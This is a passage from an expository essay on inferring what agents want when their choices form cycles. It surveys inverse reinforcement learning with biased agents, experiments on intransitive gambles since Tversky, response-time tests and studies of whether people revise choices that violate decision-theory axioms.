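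niplav also considers HodgeRank, a method that gives each option a number and tries to make the differences between the numbers match the preferences as closely as possible. With three choices of equal strength, X's number should be 1 above Y's, Y's should be 1 above Z's, and Z's should be 1 above X's. But the differences around a cycle have to add up to zero. The sum of the squared errors is smallest when all three differences are zero, so the method produces a three-way tie. That is at least impartial, but an agent that really was indifferent would switch for a penny, and the rule-follower wouldn't.

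Using the strength of each preference to break the tie can reverse a correct choice. Suppose we measure strength as the chosen gamble's probability of winning minus its probability of losing. The strengths are then 1/3 for X over Y, 1/3 for Y over Z and 1/9 for Z over X. HodgeRank now ranks the gambles X, Y, Z, which reverses the weakest choice, Z over X. If the agent wanted the highest average, that choice was correct, and its mistake was to take Y over Z.

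This doesn't count against using the methods to make preferences consistent, which is what niplav wants them for. An agent that has decided to give up its cycle may be happy with any ranking that preserves two of its three choices. But an observer trying to find out what the agent wanted before it gave up the cycle needs some other reason to choose among those rankings.

### What assumptions can add

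Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about the planner or the reward function that can't be inferred from observation alone. They think people make such assumptions all the time. We often agree about what other people want and where they have gone wrong. Since the theorems apply to us too, we must share some assumptions that we didn't learn by observing behaviour.

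In the case of the lesson on averages, the observer also has to assume that the explanation improved the agent's planner and left its reward function unchanged. A manipulative advertisement also changes what people choose, and one could say either that it changed what they wanted or that it made them act against what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions can fit the same behaviour before and after the advertisement. Most people would call the lesson a correction and the advertisement a manipulation, but they can't draw that distinction from the change in behaviour alone.

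Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that agents choose well apart from random slips. In the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value to the agent and β is higher for agents that slip less often. If the observer gives each gamble one fixed value, this model fits the rule-follower's choices badly. If the rule-follower goes through its cycle 20 times without variation, the best-fitting values for X, Y and Z are equal. Under the model, each of its 60 choices is then a fair coin toss, and the chance of getting this pattern is less than one in a billion billion.

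People's errors also follow patterns. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She presumably underestimated the work and wanted to finish on time. Random error doesn't explain why she was late rather than early. An observer who blamed her lateness on a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night.

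According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers can improve on the usual assumption by describing people's errors by hand or by having a program learn them from data.

### Inferring errors and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) specifies two kinds of error by hand: false beliefs and giving in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the agent is. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and the $110, still a day away, is worth $55, so the agent takes the $100.

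Their simulated agents walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, but stops at a donut store on the way and eats there instead. This is odd even if she wanted donuts, because another branch of the donut store was closer to where she started. One explanation is that she preferred the cafe and didn't foresee that she would be tempted. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donuts.

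The researchers' program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error. It calculates how likely each combination is to produce the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given that route. For Alice, it infers that either her choices are very random or she failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by so much that she could have resisted them. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, the program finds that she could also have made the detour because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

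Evans and his coauthors then compared the program's inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them earlier trips on which it had gone to the cafe. These people rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation of the routes. In another experiment, 71 people who weren't given this background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were also the three the program scored highest, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

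In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat twice at the donut store and once at the cafe, which it reached by Beth's long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought it did. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that the agent preferred donuts.

The agreement in the last experiment is weaker than it looks. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, 54% is compatible with an even split. The 54% is also a share of people, whereas 0.59 is one program's degree of confidence, so the two numbers needn't match even if people reason exactly as the program does. The agent is a drawing on a grid, so nobody can check who was right about it. The experiments do support the claim that the program's normative assumptions resemble people's. Evans and colleagues relied on people being good at judging preferences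 in simple, familiar situations, and wanted later work to find a different standard.

### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming in advance which errors an agent makes. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated agent moving through mazes, then used the network to infer the agent's rewards. They still had to assume that the agent plans the same way across similar mazes. Even then, an agent that seeks some reward behaves just like one that tries to avoid it and always fails. So they also assumed either that they knew the agent's rewards in some of the mazes or that its planning was close to optimal.

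Each method's score was the percentage of the possible true reward collected by a route planned with its inferred rewards. Across twelve kinds of agent, most of them biased, a network trained to assume perfect planning averaged 67%, and one trained to assume random errors averaged 80%. A method that learned the planner from mazes with known rewards averaged 90%. One that learned the planner and the rewards together averaged 86% when it started from near-optimal planning and about 3% when it did not.

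The version that scored 3% was nevertheless the best at predicting behavior. When the researchers moved the walls of the maze, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of an agent that plans perfectly, while the version that started from near-optimal planning predicted 64%. The 3% version's planner and reward function together fitted the behavior well, but the reward function was almost useless as a guide to what the agent wanted. Theorem 1 shows that such a pair is possible, and this one arose without anyone deliberately constructing it.

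Learning the planner also raised scores by less than using a neural network lowered them. For an agent that plans perfectly, an exact model of planning scored 98%, while the learned planners scored 86% to 87%. Better networks might close this gap, but they would still need the assumptions.

### When the model of the error is wrong

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then measured how much probability an observer gave to each agent's true reward function. An observer that treated a systematic bias as random error could do worse than one that ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess.

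For example, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes that the agent saw both concludes that the agent values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

A bias often helped the observer infer what the agent wanted, if the observer knew exactly what the bias was. Chan and colleagues tested different types of bias in randomly generated environments, and all but one could, at some level of severity, reveal more about the agent's wants than perfect rationality did. In one simulated maze, a rational agent always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted agent goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth something, so the observer can tell from its route whether it is. In a driving simulation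 with four possible reward functions, the driver with the longest planning horizon behaved much the same under all of them, so the observer learned almost nothing. The observer learned about half of what there was to know from the most short-sighted driver.

The three gambles show that a known error can also hide what an agent wants. If an observer knows that an agent always picks the gamble more likely to win, the agent's choices reveal only that it prefers bigger prizes to smaller ones. A cautious agent and one that wants the highest average prize would choose identically if both used this method. So the observer still couldn't tell whether the agent's mistake was to take X over Y or Y over Z.

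Real observers rarely know the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias, but not its severity, was often enough to do much better than assuming random error. Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They proved that if an observer is even slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts the future, or about what its actions lead to, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be anywhere near the true one. Being wrong about the amount of random error in the Boltzmann model, by contrast, does no harm.

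A loan shows why the discount rate matters. Suppose an agent values a pound tomorrow at 90p today. A loan of £100 today with £111.11 to repay tomorrow is then worth nothing to it, so adding the loan to one of its options doesn't change its behaviour. An observer who thinks the agent values tomorrow's pound at 89p will calculate that the loan is worth £1.11. If the loan is a million times larger, so is the error, which can then outweigh everything else the agent wants.

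The two findings are compatible. Skalse and Abate asked for a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, including ones involving enormous loans. Chan and colleagues measured average performance on small sets of fairly ordinary reward functions. An observer who can exclude unusual reward functions may do much better than the worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest this as a way around some of their results. But excluding them requires another assumption about what the agent wants, which could wrongly rule out the agent's true reward function.

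Chan and colleagues used simulated agents partly because they couldn't have scored the results on real people. They would have needed to know what the people really wanted, and they would have had to infer that from the people's behaviour or statements.

### Looking at how the agent chooses

The theorems concern only an agent's behaviour, and two agents can behave identically for different reasons. Looking at how the agents compute their choices might therefore distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold, which means giving up the hand.

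Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is *below* 50%. The first program is evidently pursuing money and the second is pursuing Bob. Her decision to call doesn't reveal this difference, although with a human Alice one could learn a lot by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand.

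Reading the code this way assumes that a variable labeled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, but a programmer could have given it a misleading name. Brain activity has no labels, so researchers have to work out what it represents or rely on indirect evidence, such as how long people take to choose.

The rule-follower is a harder case than Alice, because its code might be the same whether it wanted money or wanted to win. Either way, the program could list the nine combinations of prizes, count how often each gamble pays more, and take the one with the higher count. We could not tell from those instructions whether the count is the agent's goal or its poor estimate of something else.

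The rest of the program might help show what the agent wants. Suppose another part records the money won and replaces the counting rule whenever the total is too low. It would then be natural to say that the agent wants money and uses the count as a means. This still assumes that an agent's ends are whatever it uses to correct its methods, and that assumption needs some care. Natural selection also corrects animals' methods, by favouring those that leave more surviving offspring, but an animal needn't want surviving offspring.

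## Whether cycles in human choices are more than noise

People who face the same two options twice often choose differently the second time. If they do this at random, some will produce cycles by accident. Before treating a cycle as evidence about someone's values, an observer therefore has to show that it isn't noise, meaning random variation that reflects no lasting difference in what the person wants. Researchers have reported cycles in people's choices since the 1950s, and they still disagree about how many are more than noise.

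### Tversky's five gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment in 1969. He used five gambles, each of which pays one prize or nothing. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, who later repeated the experiment, list them as follows:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
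|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 33% | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 38% | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 42% | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 46% | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky drew the chances as slices of a pie chart and didn't print the numbers, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, while their prizes plainly differed. He designed the gambles to detect people who follow a rule called a lexicographic semi-order. They compare the chances first and choose the gamble more likely to win if the difference is big enough to matter. Otherwise, they choose the one with the bigger prize.

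Suppose a difference has to exceed ten percentage points to matter. The chances of A and C differ by about eight points, so the person takes A for its prize. C and E also differ by about eight points, so the person takes C. But A and E differ by about 17 points, so the person takes E for its better chance, which completes a cycle.

Tversky tried the gambles on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose answers looked most intransitive. Each then chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to keep them from remembering earlier answers. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Four of the eight appeared to have the predicted cycle on A, C and E, according to Birnbaum and Gutierrez. In a supplementary study of 36 people Tversky had not screened, 13 met a looser standard. They took the bigger prize in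 at least 75% of their choices between neighboring gambles, and preferred E to A.

Tversky picked the students who seemed most likely to choose in cycles, so his main experiment is weak evidence of how common cycles are. It could still show that some people have them, depending on what we should conclude about someone who chooses A over C 14 times and C over A six times.

### Majorities that form a cycle

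Transitivity is a condition on preferences, but the data are frequencies. Write P(X, Y) for the probability that a person takes X when offered X and Y. Tversky's standard leads to a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

whenever P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z) are both at least 1/2, P(X, Z) is at least 1/2 too.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(X, Z) to be at least as large as the larger of P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z). Suppose someone chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. The weak condition requires her to choose X over Z at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition at least 80%. An agent with fixed values and Boltzmann errors meets the strong condition, because X's lead in value over Z is the sum of X's lead over Y and Y's lead over Z, and the agent errs less often when the lead is larger. If the person in this example chose X over Z 60% of the time, she would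 fail the strong condition, but her majority choices would still fit the ranking X, Y, Z. They would form a cycle only if she failed the weak condition.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that even a majority cycle needn't come from a cyclic preference. In its example, a student meets his dissertation adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The student begins to doubt that she is rational, but she always picks the place nearer to where she has been teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day.

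| Day | Her ranking, nearest first |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

She ranks A above B on Mondays and Fridays, B above C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C above A on Wednesdays and Fridays. The days are like Condorcet's three voters, each with a consistent ranking. On all three days the adviser wants a short walk, and only the best means to it varies.

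Still, not every set of frequencies can come from a mixture of rankings. In any ranking of X, Y and Z, at most two of the statements "X is above Y", "Y is above Z" and "Z is above X" are true, because all three together would be a cycle. At least one is true, because if all three were false, the opposite cycle would hold. If a person's ranking varies from one choice to the next, each probability is the share of the time that the corresponding statement is true. So the three must satisfy:

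1 ≤ P(X, Y) + P(Y, Z) + P(Z, X) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality. The adviser's frequencies add up to exactly 2, so they satisfy it. An agent that made the same cyclic choices every time would have frequencies that add up to 3. With up to five options and no ties allowed, any frequencies that satisfy the inequality for every three options could have come from a mixture of rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser, who takes A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices match the ranking A, B, C, so she meets the weak condition. But her frequencies around the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1. If she always picked the nearer place, she would have to take A over C at least 80% of the time, wherever she taught.

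### Tversky's data reconsidered

Six of Tversky's eight students had choice frequencies that broke the triangle inequality for at least one set of three gambles. But someone whose underlying probabilities satisfy the inequality can still break it by chance in 20 choices per pair. When Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for this, only one of the six had a statistically significant violation. They thought even this one might be due to chance, since Tversky had selected the students for their apparent cycles.

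Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had reached a similar result for weak stochastic transitivity in 1985, when they applied the correct statistical test and found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Few researchers seem to have noticed this correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. Iverson and two other colleagues later reanalyzed Tversky's data with Bayesian statistics and concluded that it did violate the weak condition. This matters less than it might seem, because the first adviser violates that condition too.

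The 2011 paper also tests 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier studies. Twelve fell outside the range that mixtures of rankings allow, four of them significantly. Testing 107 sets at the usual 5% level should produce about five significant results by chance even if every set came from a mixture of rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not screened. They raised the prizes for inflation and added two new sets of gambles. In one, every gamble was worth $8.80 on average. In the other, the prizes were gift certificates for goods such as coffee and movie rentals. Each student made 818 choices. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequality in the cash gambles, doing so in both sets, and none did with the gift certificates.

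This is good evidence that Tversky's gambles rarely produce cycles too regular for a mixture of rankings to explain, but weaker evidence that the students had rankings. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice easily satisfies the triangle inequality, because the three frequencies add up to about 1.5. One student's choices among the $8.80 gambles fitted the mixture model perfectly, yet 49 of the 200 sets of three choices that the researchers checked were cycles, and coin tosses would produce about 50. Someone who followed one cycle half the time and its opposite the other half would also satisfy the inequality, without ever having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data, but they prefer the simpler model.

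### People who repeat a cycle

Birnbaum and Gutierrez counted how many people gave the same cyclic answers twice. They showed Tversky's gambles to 417 students, and the same gambles with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. Each student saw every pair twice, with other choices in between and the positions of the two gambles swapped the second time.

A cycle that came from carelessness should usually disappear the second time, and most did. Of the 417 students, 33 chose in a cycle on A, C and E the first time and 53 did the second time, but only ten chose in the same cycle both times.

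| | Original prizes (417 students) | Prizes 100 times as large (327 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Tversky's cycle | 5 | 1 |
| Repeated the opposite cycle | 5 | 1 |
| Repeated the ranking E, C, A | 220 | 189 |
| Estimated share with a true cycle | about 5% | about 1% |

The estimates in the last row come from what Birnbaum and Gutierrez call a true and error model. In this model, each person has a true preference on each pair, which stays the same during the session, but sometimes reports the wrong one. If the error rate on a pair is e, a person asked about it twice gives one right and one wrong answer with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 32% of people switch, the error rate is 20%. The researchers can therefore estimate the errors without assuming that anyone is transitive, and then work out how many true cycles they need to explain the rest of the data.

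The model didn't fit perfectly, partly because some students were more careless than others. When Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave steadier and less steady students separate error rates, the estimate for the original prizes fell to 3%. Even by Tversky's looser standard, fewer than 10% of the students in either group were intransitive, compared with 36% of his unselected participants.

Gambles that lead one person into a cycle may not work on another, so giving everybody the same gambles may miss some cycles. In 2013, economists reported a test tailored to make violations of transitivity easier to detect. They still saw only a few cycles, and couldn't rule out that random error had caused them. A theory that assumes transitivity also predicted people's choices better than the theories that don't.

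### The dispute over the three gambles

Tversky's cycle depends on people ignoring small differences, but a cycle among gambles X, Y and Z from the running example doesn't, because their prizes and chances differ a great deal. Butler and Pogrebna tested their data against weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, and concluded that some people's preferences really are intransitive. Birnbaum disagreed. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), he argued that people with varying rankings who also make errors could have produced the same patterns.

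Varying rankings can produce a majority cycle, as with the first adviser. Errors can break the triangle inequality, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show with an example inspired by Birnbaum. Suppose someone always ranks the gambles X, Y, Z, but slips 5% of the time on X against Y, 5% on Y against Z, and 25% on X against Z. The frequencies around the cycle are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15. The second adviser could likewise have a single fixed ranking and slip 10%, 10% and 30% of the time. It would be a little odd for her to slip most often on the two places furthest apart in her ranking, but the frequencies don't rule it out.

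Even together, varying rankings and errors can explain only some majority cycles if people slip less than half the time on every pair, and equally often whatever their ranking is at that moment. Under these assumptions, slips pull each frequency towards 50%. In a majority cycle all three frequencies are above 50%, so slips can only have lowered their sum, which would be at most 2 without them. A majority cycle whose underlying probabilities add up to more than 2 would therefore be strong evidence against this explanation, though not conclusive, because the assumptions about slips could be wrong.

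### What response times add

People take longer to choose between nearly equal options. Psychologists have known this for more than a century, and it holds for choices between gambles as well as for judgments about which of two lines is longer. In 2021, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer used response times to infer preferences that choice frequencies alone do not determine, assuming that people's preferences are transitive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2024 paper to look for cycles.

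In this model, each pair of options has a strength of preference v(X, Y), which is positive if the person prefers X and negative if she prefers Y. The strength she acts on varies around v(X, Y) from one occasion to the next, and she chooses X if it is positive. The further that strength is from zero, the faster she chooses.

The first adviser shows why speed is informative. Suppose she answers faster when one place is much nearer than the other. On Mondays and Fridays she chooses A, which is one position above B in her ranking. On Wednesdays she chooses B, which is two positions above A. She therefore chooses A twice as often but chooses B faster. If each position in the ranking counts equally, her average preference between the two is (1 + 1 − 2)/3 = 0.

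Write F(X, Y)(t) for the share of her choices of X over Y that she makes within time t. The data reveal that she prefers X to Y if, for every t,

P(X, Y) × F(X, Y)(t) ≥ P(Y, X) × F(Y, X)(t)

and the left side is larger for at least some t. In other words, whatever deadline an observer picks, she has chosen X at least as often as Y by then. The adviser fails this test for A against B, because with a short enough deadline only her choices of B remain.

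No mixture of rankings can pass the test for every pair in a cycle. If each option has a single value at any moment, the differences X − Y, Y − Z and Z − X add up to zero at that moment, so their averages also add up to zero and can't all be positive. Errors don't change this as long as they average zero, even if they are lopsided enough to make a person usually choose the option she likes less. This condition allows a much wider range of errors than Birnbaum's model does.

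### Cycles classed as genuine

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments. Clintin Davis-Stober, who co-wrote the 2011 reanalysis, ran one with two colleagues, and Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues ran the other with people in a brain scanner. Both experiments used gambles like Tversky's, each with a single prize and a single probability of winning it.

The choices of Kalenscher's participant 26 show how the test works. The participant chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 55% of the time, the 32% chance of $475 over a 35% chance of $450 80% of the time, and the 35% chance of $450 over the 29% chance of $500 60% of the time. These majority choices form a cycle in the direction Tversky predicted. But the response times didn't reveal a preference on the last pair, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues left the case undecided.

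Participant 27 went the other way round, taking the better chance when the gambles were close and the bigger prize when they were far apart:

| Preferred gamble | Refused gamble | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $400 at 41% | $425 at 38% | 65% |
| $425 at 38% | $450 at 35% | 90% |
| $450 at 35% | $400 at 41% | 60% |

Here the response times revealed all three preferences, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classified the cycle as genuine. The frequencies also add up to 2.15, which violates the triangle inequality.

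The overall results are below, with percentages averaged across participants. A loop is any set of options arranged in a circle, so that a person compares each with the next.

| | Davis-Stober's experiment | Kalenscher's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Times each person faced each pair | 48 | 20 |
| Choices with a revealed preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
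| Share of those loops that were cycles | 19% | 14% |
| Share of majority cycles classed as genuine | 19% | 40% |

The last two rows measure different things. In Kalenscher's experiment, 14% of the loops that the method could fully classify were cycles. Of all the majority cycles, including those the method couldn't fully classify, 40% passed the test. The other 60% may be noise or genuine, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their count as a lower limit.

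They also rule out tiredness and distraction as explanations, since cycles were no more common in the second half of a session than in the first. In Davis-Stober's experiment, some sessions had a four-second time limit, which made no significant difference either.

Chance makes it less clear that the count is a lower limit. The theorem is about exact probabilities, and a few dozen choices give only a rough estimate of them. Participant 27 chose $450 over $400 in 12 of 20 choices, and a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses 25% of the time. Suppose someone tossed a coin for all 20 choices and took a random time over each. If we applied the condition directly to the recorded times, we would find a "preference" one way or the other about 35% of the time, because one option would happen never to fall behind. All three pairs in a triple would meet the condition about 4% of the time,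 and a quarter of those triples would be cycles.

The participants were clearly not choosing at random, since the method revealed preferences on far more than 35% of their choices. But a person could have clear preferences on some pairs and be nearly indifferent on others, and chance could then complete a cycle. Repeating each pair more times would help settle how often this happens.

The method also assumes that response speed is related to strength of preference in the same way for both options in a pair. This could fail if, for example, a large prize draws attention and people who choose it answer quickly even when they hardly prefer it. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) work out what response times can reveal under different assumptions about this relationship, including that it varies from one decision problem to another. They checked the 2021 method's predictions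 of new choices in an existing dataset and found them more accurate when they depended less on the relationship being the same everywhere. This supports the general approach, although it isn't a test of cycles.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences and Behavioural Anomalies* (Alos-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2026), a newer version of the 2024 paper, applies the method to several datasets and again concludes that a substantial proportion of violations are genuine. Other researchers remain doubtful, and *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes violations as rare and open to debate.

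### Stable cycles and faulty rules

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a preference genuine if it isn't noise, whether or not it is a terminal value. The rule-follower's choice frequencies add up to 3, which no mixture of rankings could produce, but the agent may want only money and have a bad rule for getting it. Repeating or timing the choices would show that the rule is stable, but not what the agent uses it for.

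Birnbaum and Gutierrez found a small group of people whose stable cycles probably came from a mistake. In a second experiment, they showed some participants Tversky's pie charts alone and others the same charts with the percentages printed on them. They estimated that about 6% of those who saw the charts alone had a true cycle, compared with less than 2% of those who also saw the percentages.

The difference could arise because people judged two similar slices to be the same size. A's slice would look the same size as C's, and C's the same size as E's, but A's would look smaller than E's. The person's belief about a gamble's chances would then depend on which gamble was next to it, and a false belief can produce a cycle only if it varies in this way.

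Birnbaum and Gutierrez also tested whether these people were using Tversky's rule. They offered a choice between a gamble that pays $7.25 or $1.25 and a safer one that pays $4.25 or $3.25, with the same chance of the better prize in both. Someone using the rule compares one feature at a time and ignores the chance because it is equal, so they choose the same way whether it is 5% or 95%. But most people took the safer gamble at 5% and the riskier one at 95%. Of the 37 students who met Tversky's looser standard for intransitivity, 26 made this switch both times they were tested. They were apparently weighing chances against prizes in an ordinary way, but misjudging the chances.

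Misjudged slices can't explain every cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the most common kind involves a series of small trades that people wouldn't accept as one large trade. Someone might repeatedly give up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much lower chance to get all the money back. Baumann could say that such a person is like Fred, who cares about large differences out of proportion to small ones. But the person could also be ignoring or exaggerating differences that they would weigh evenly if they did the arithmetic.

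Participant 27's three gambles offered prizes of $400, $425 and $450, and paid $164, $161.50 and $157.50 on average. For someone who wants the highest average, the first two preferences in the cycle are right and the last is wrong, because it puts the $450 gamble, the worst of the three, above the $400 gamble, the best. The experimenters converted dollars into euros at 100 to one, so this mistake would lose about six and a half cents on average. Participant 27 might not have noticed the loss, or might have noticed it and thought the chance of a bigger prize was worth it. The response times fit both explanations. To tell which is right, an observer would have to point out the cycle and see whether the participant wanted to change any of the choices.

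## Whether people stand by their intransitive choices

Someone who learns that her choices form a cycle can change one of them or keep them all. Some economists treat a choice she changes as a mistake and a choice she keeps as an expression of something she values. Her response might also show which choice was the mistake, which can't be determined from the cycle alone. In a cycle of three choices, for example, she might readily change one but refuse to change the other two.

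### Arguments for and against an axiom

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried a version of this test in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), though they were studying independence rather than transitivity. Suppose you prefer gamble A to gamble B. You then learn that you will play your chosen gamble only if a coin lands heads, and will get £5 if it lands tails. Independence requires you to still choose A, because tails pays the same whichever gamble you choose.

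Slovic and Tversky asked people about gambles that often lead them to break this rule, then gave them arguments for and against their choices. Few people changed their answers, according to *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022). Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that Slovic and Tversky's study had only 29 participants, whose choices were hypothetical. But Humphrey and Kruse confirmed the result in 2024 and 2025 by modern experimental standards. They challenged people's earlier choices with statements about the particular gambles, which also brought out the reasons people might have had for those choices. Even so, people often kept their original choices.

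Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, report that in two studies from 1968 and 1979, people found transitivity compelling and wanted to correct their violations of it. But Bayle et al. also criticize this early work because its samples were small, its incentives were weak or missing, and the researchers helped guide the revisions.

### Asking for a rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck measured whether people accept a rule separately from what they choose. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks an axiom and the person would change the choice after fully understanding the conflict. Their 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered 18 rules for choosing between gambles. Six were axioms from decision theory, including transitivity, and six were "control axioms", which require the opposite. For example, the opposite of transitivity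 requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. The other six were meaningless rules, added to make the opposites harder to spot.

For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a future choice for them or to choose themselves. Colored circles stood for the gambles, which could have prizes from $0 to $30, so participants didn't know which gambles the rule would apply to. The researchers paid each participant for one decision drawn at random, so each answer could affect her earnings. If they drew the decision about transitivity, the participant first chose between A and B and between B and C. Suppose she chose A and then B. If she had asked for the rule, she automatically got A rather than C. Otherwise, she chose between A and C herself.

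Participants then made 33 choices among gambles that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each violation beside the rule they had asked for. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither.

Most participants (83%) wanted their choices to follow transitivity, while 11% wanted them to follow the opposite rule. Of those who wanted transitivity, 43% violated it at least once. The table shows what people did about these violations and about conflicts between their choices and the opposite rule.

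| Response | Transitivity (41 violations) | Its opposite (22 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the conflict alone | 17% | 23% |
| Gave up the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Changed gambles to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Did both, or changed gambles without making them fit | 12% | 27% |

The right-hand column covers people who had asked for a rule that requires cycles but then chose transitively. None of them kept the rule and changed their choices to be cyclic. This is good evidence that participants weren't just changing their choices to match whatever rule the researchers showed them, although only about a dozen people had asked for the rule that requires cycles.

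### One axiom at a time

Across all six axioms, participants changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 47% of violations and gave up the axiom in 13%. Bayle and colleagues reproduced Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures from the original data, then reanalyzed the data. The original test treated every violation as independent, even when several came from the same person, and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of violations that each person removed by changing gambles, separately for each rule. They then compared the shares for each axiom and its opposite.

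The first two columns of figures below are Nielsen and Rehbeck's, and the last column gives the result of the reanalysis.

| Axiom | What it requires | Asked for it | Violations resolved by changing gambles | Clear difference from its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A over B and B over C go with A over C | 83% | 66% | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Anyone who takes A from A, B and C also takes A from A and B | 83% | 78% | Yes |
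| Consistency | Anyone who takes A over B once always does | 85% | 79% | No |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two gambles share doesn't reverse the choice | 82% | 55% | No |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't reverse the choice | 83% | 34% | No |
| Dominance | If A is at least as likely as B to reach every level of prize, take A | 90% | 29% | No |

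A "no" in the last column doesn't always mean that people stood by their choices. For example, people corrected violations of consistency about as often as any other violations, but only 5% had asked for the opposite of consistency, so there was almost nobody to compare them with.

The figures for dominance suggest that the choices people keep don't always express their values. For someone who wants only money, violating dominance is an error, because the gamble she refused was at least as likely to pay any given amount or more. Yet 90% of participants asked for their choices to follow this axiom, and when their choices violated it, they left the conflict in place 49% of the time. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to see how rules about mixtures of gambles apply to their choices. They conclude that violations of independence reflect a rejection of that axiom, but the same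 difficulty could explain those violations too.

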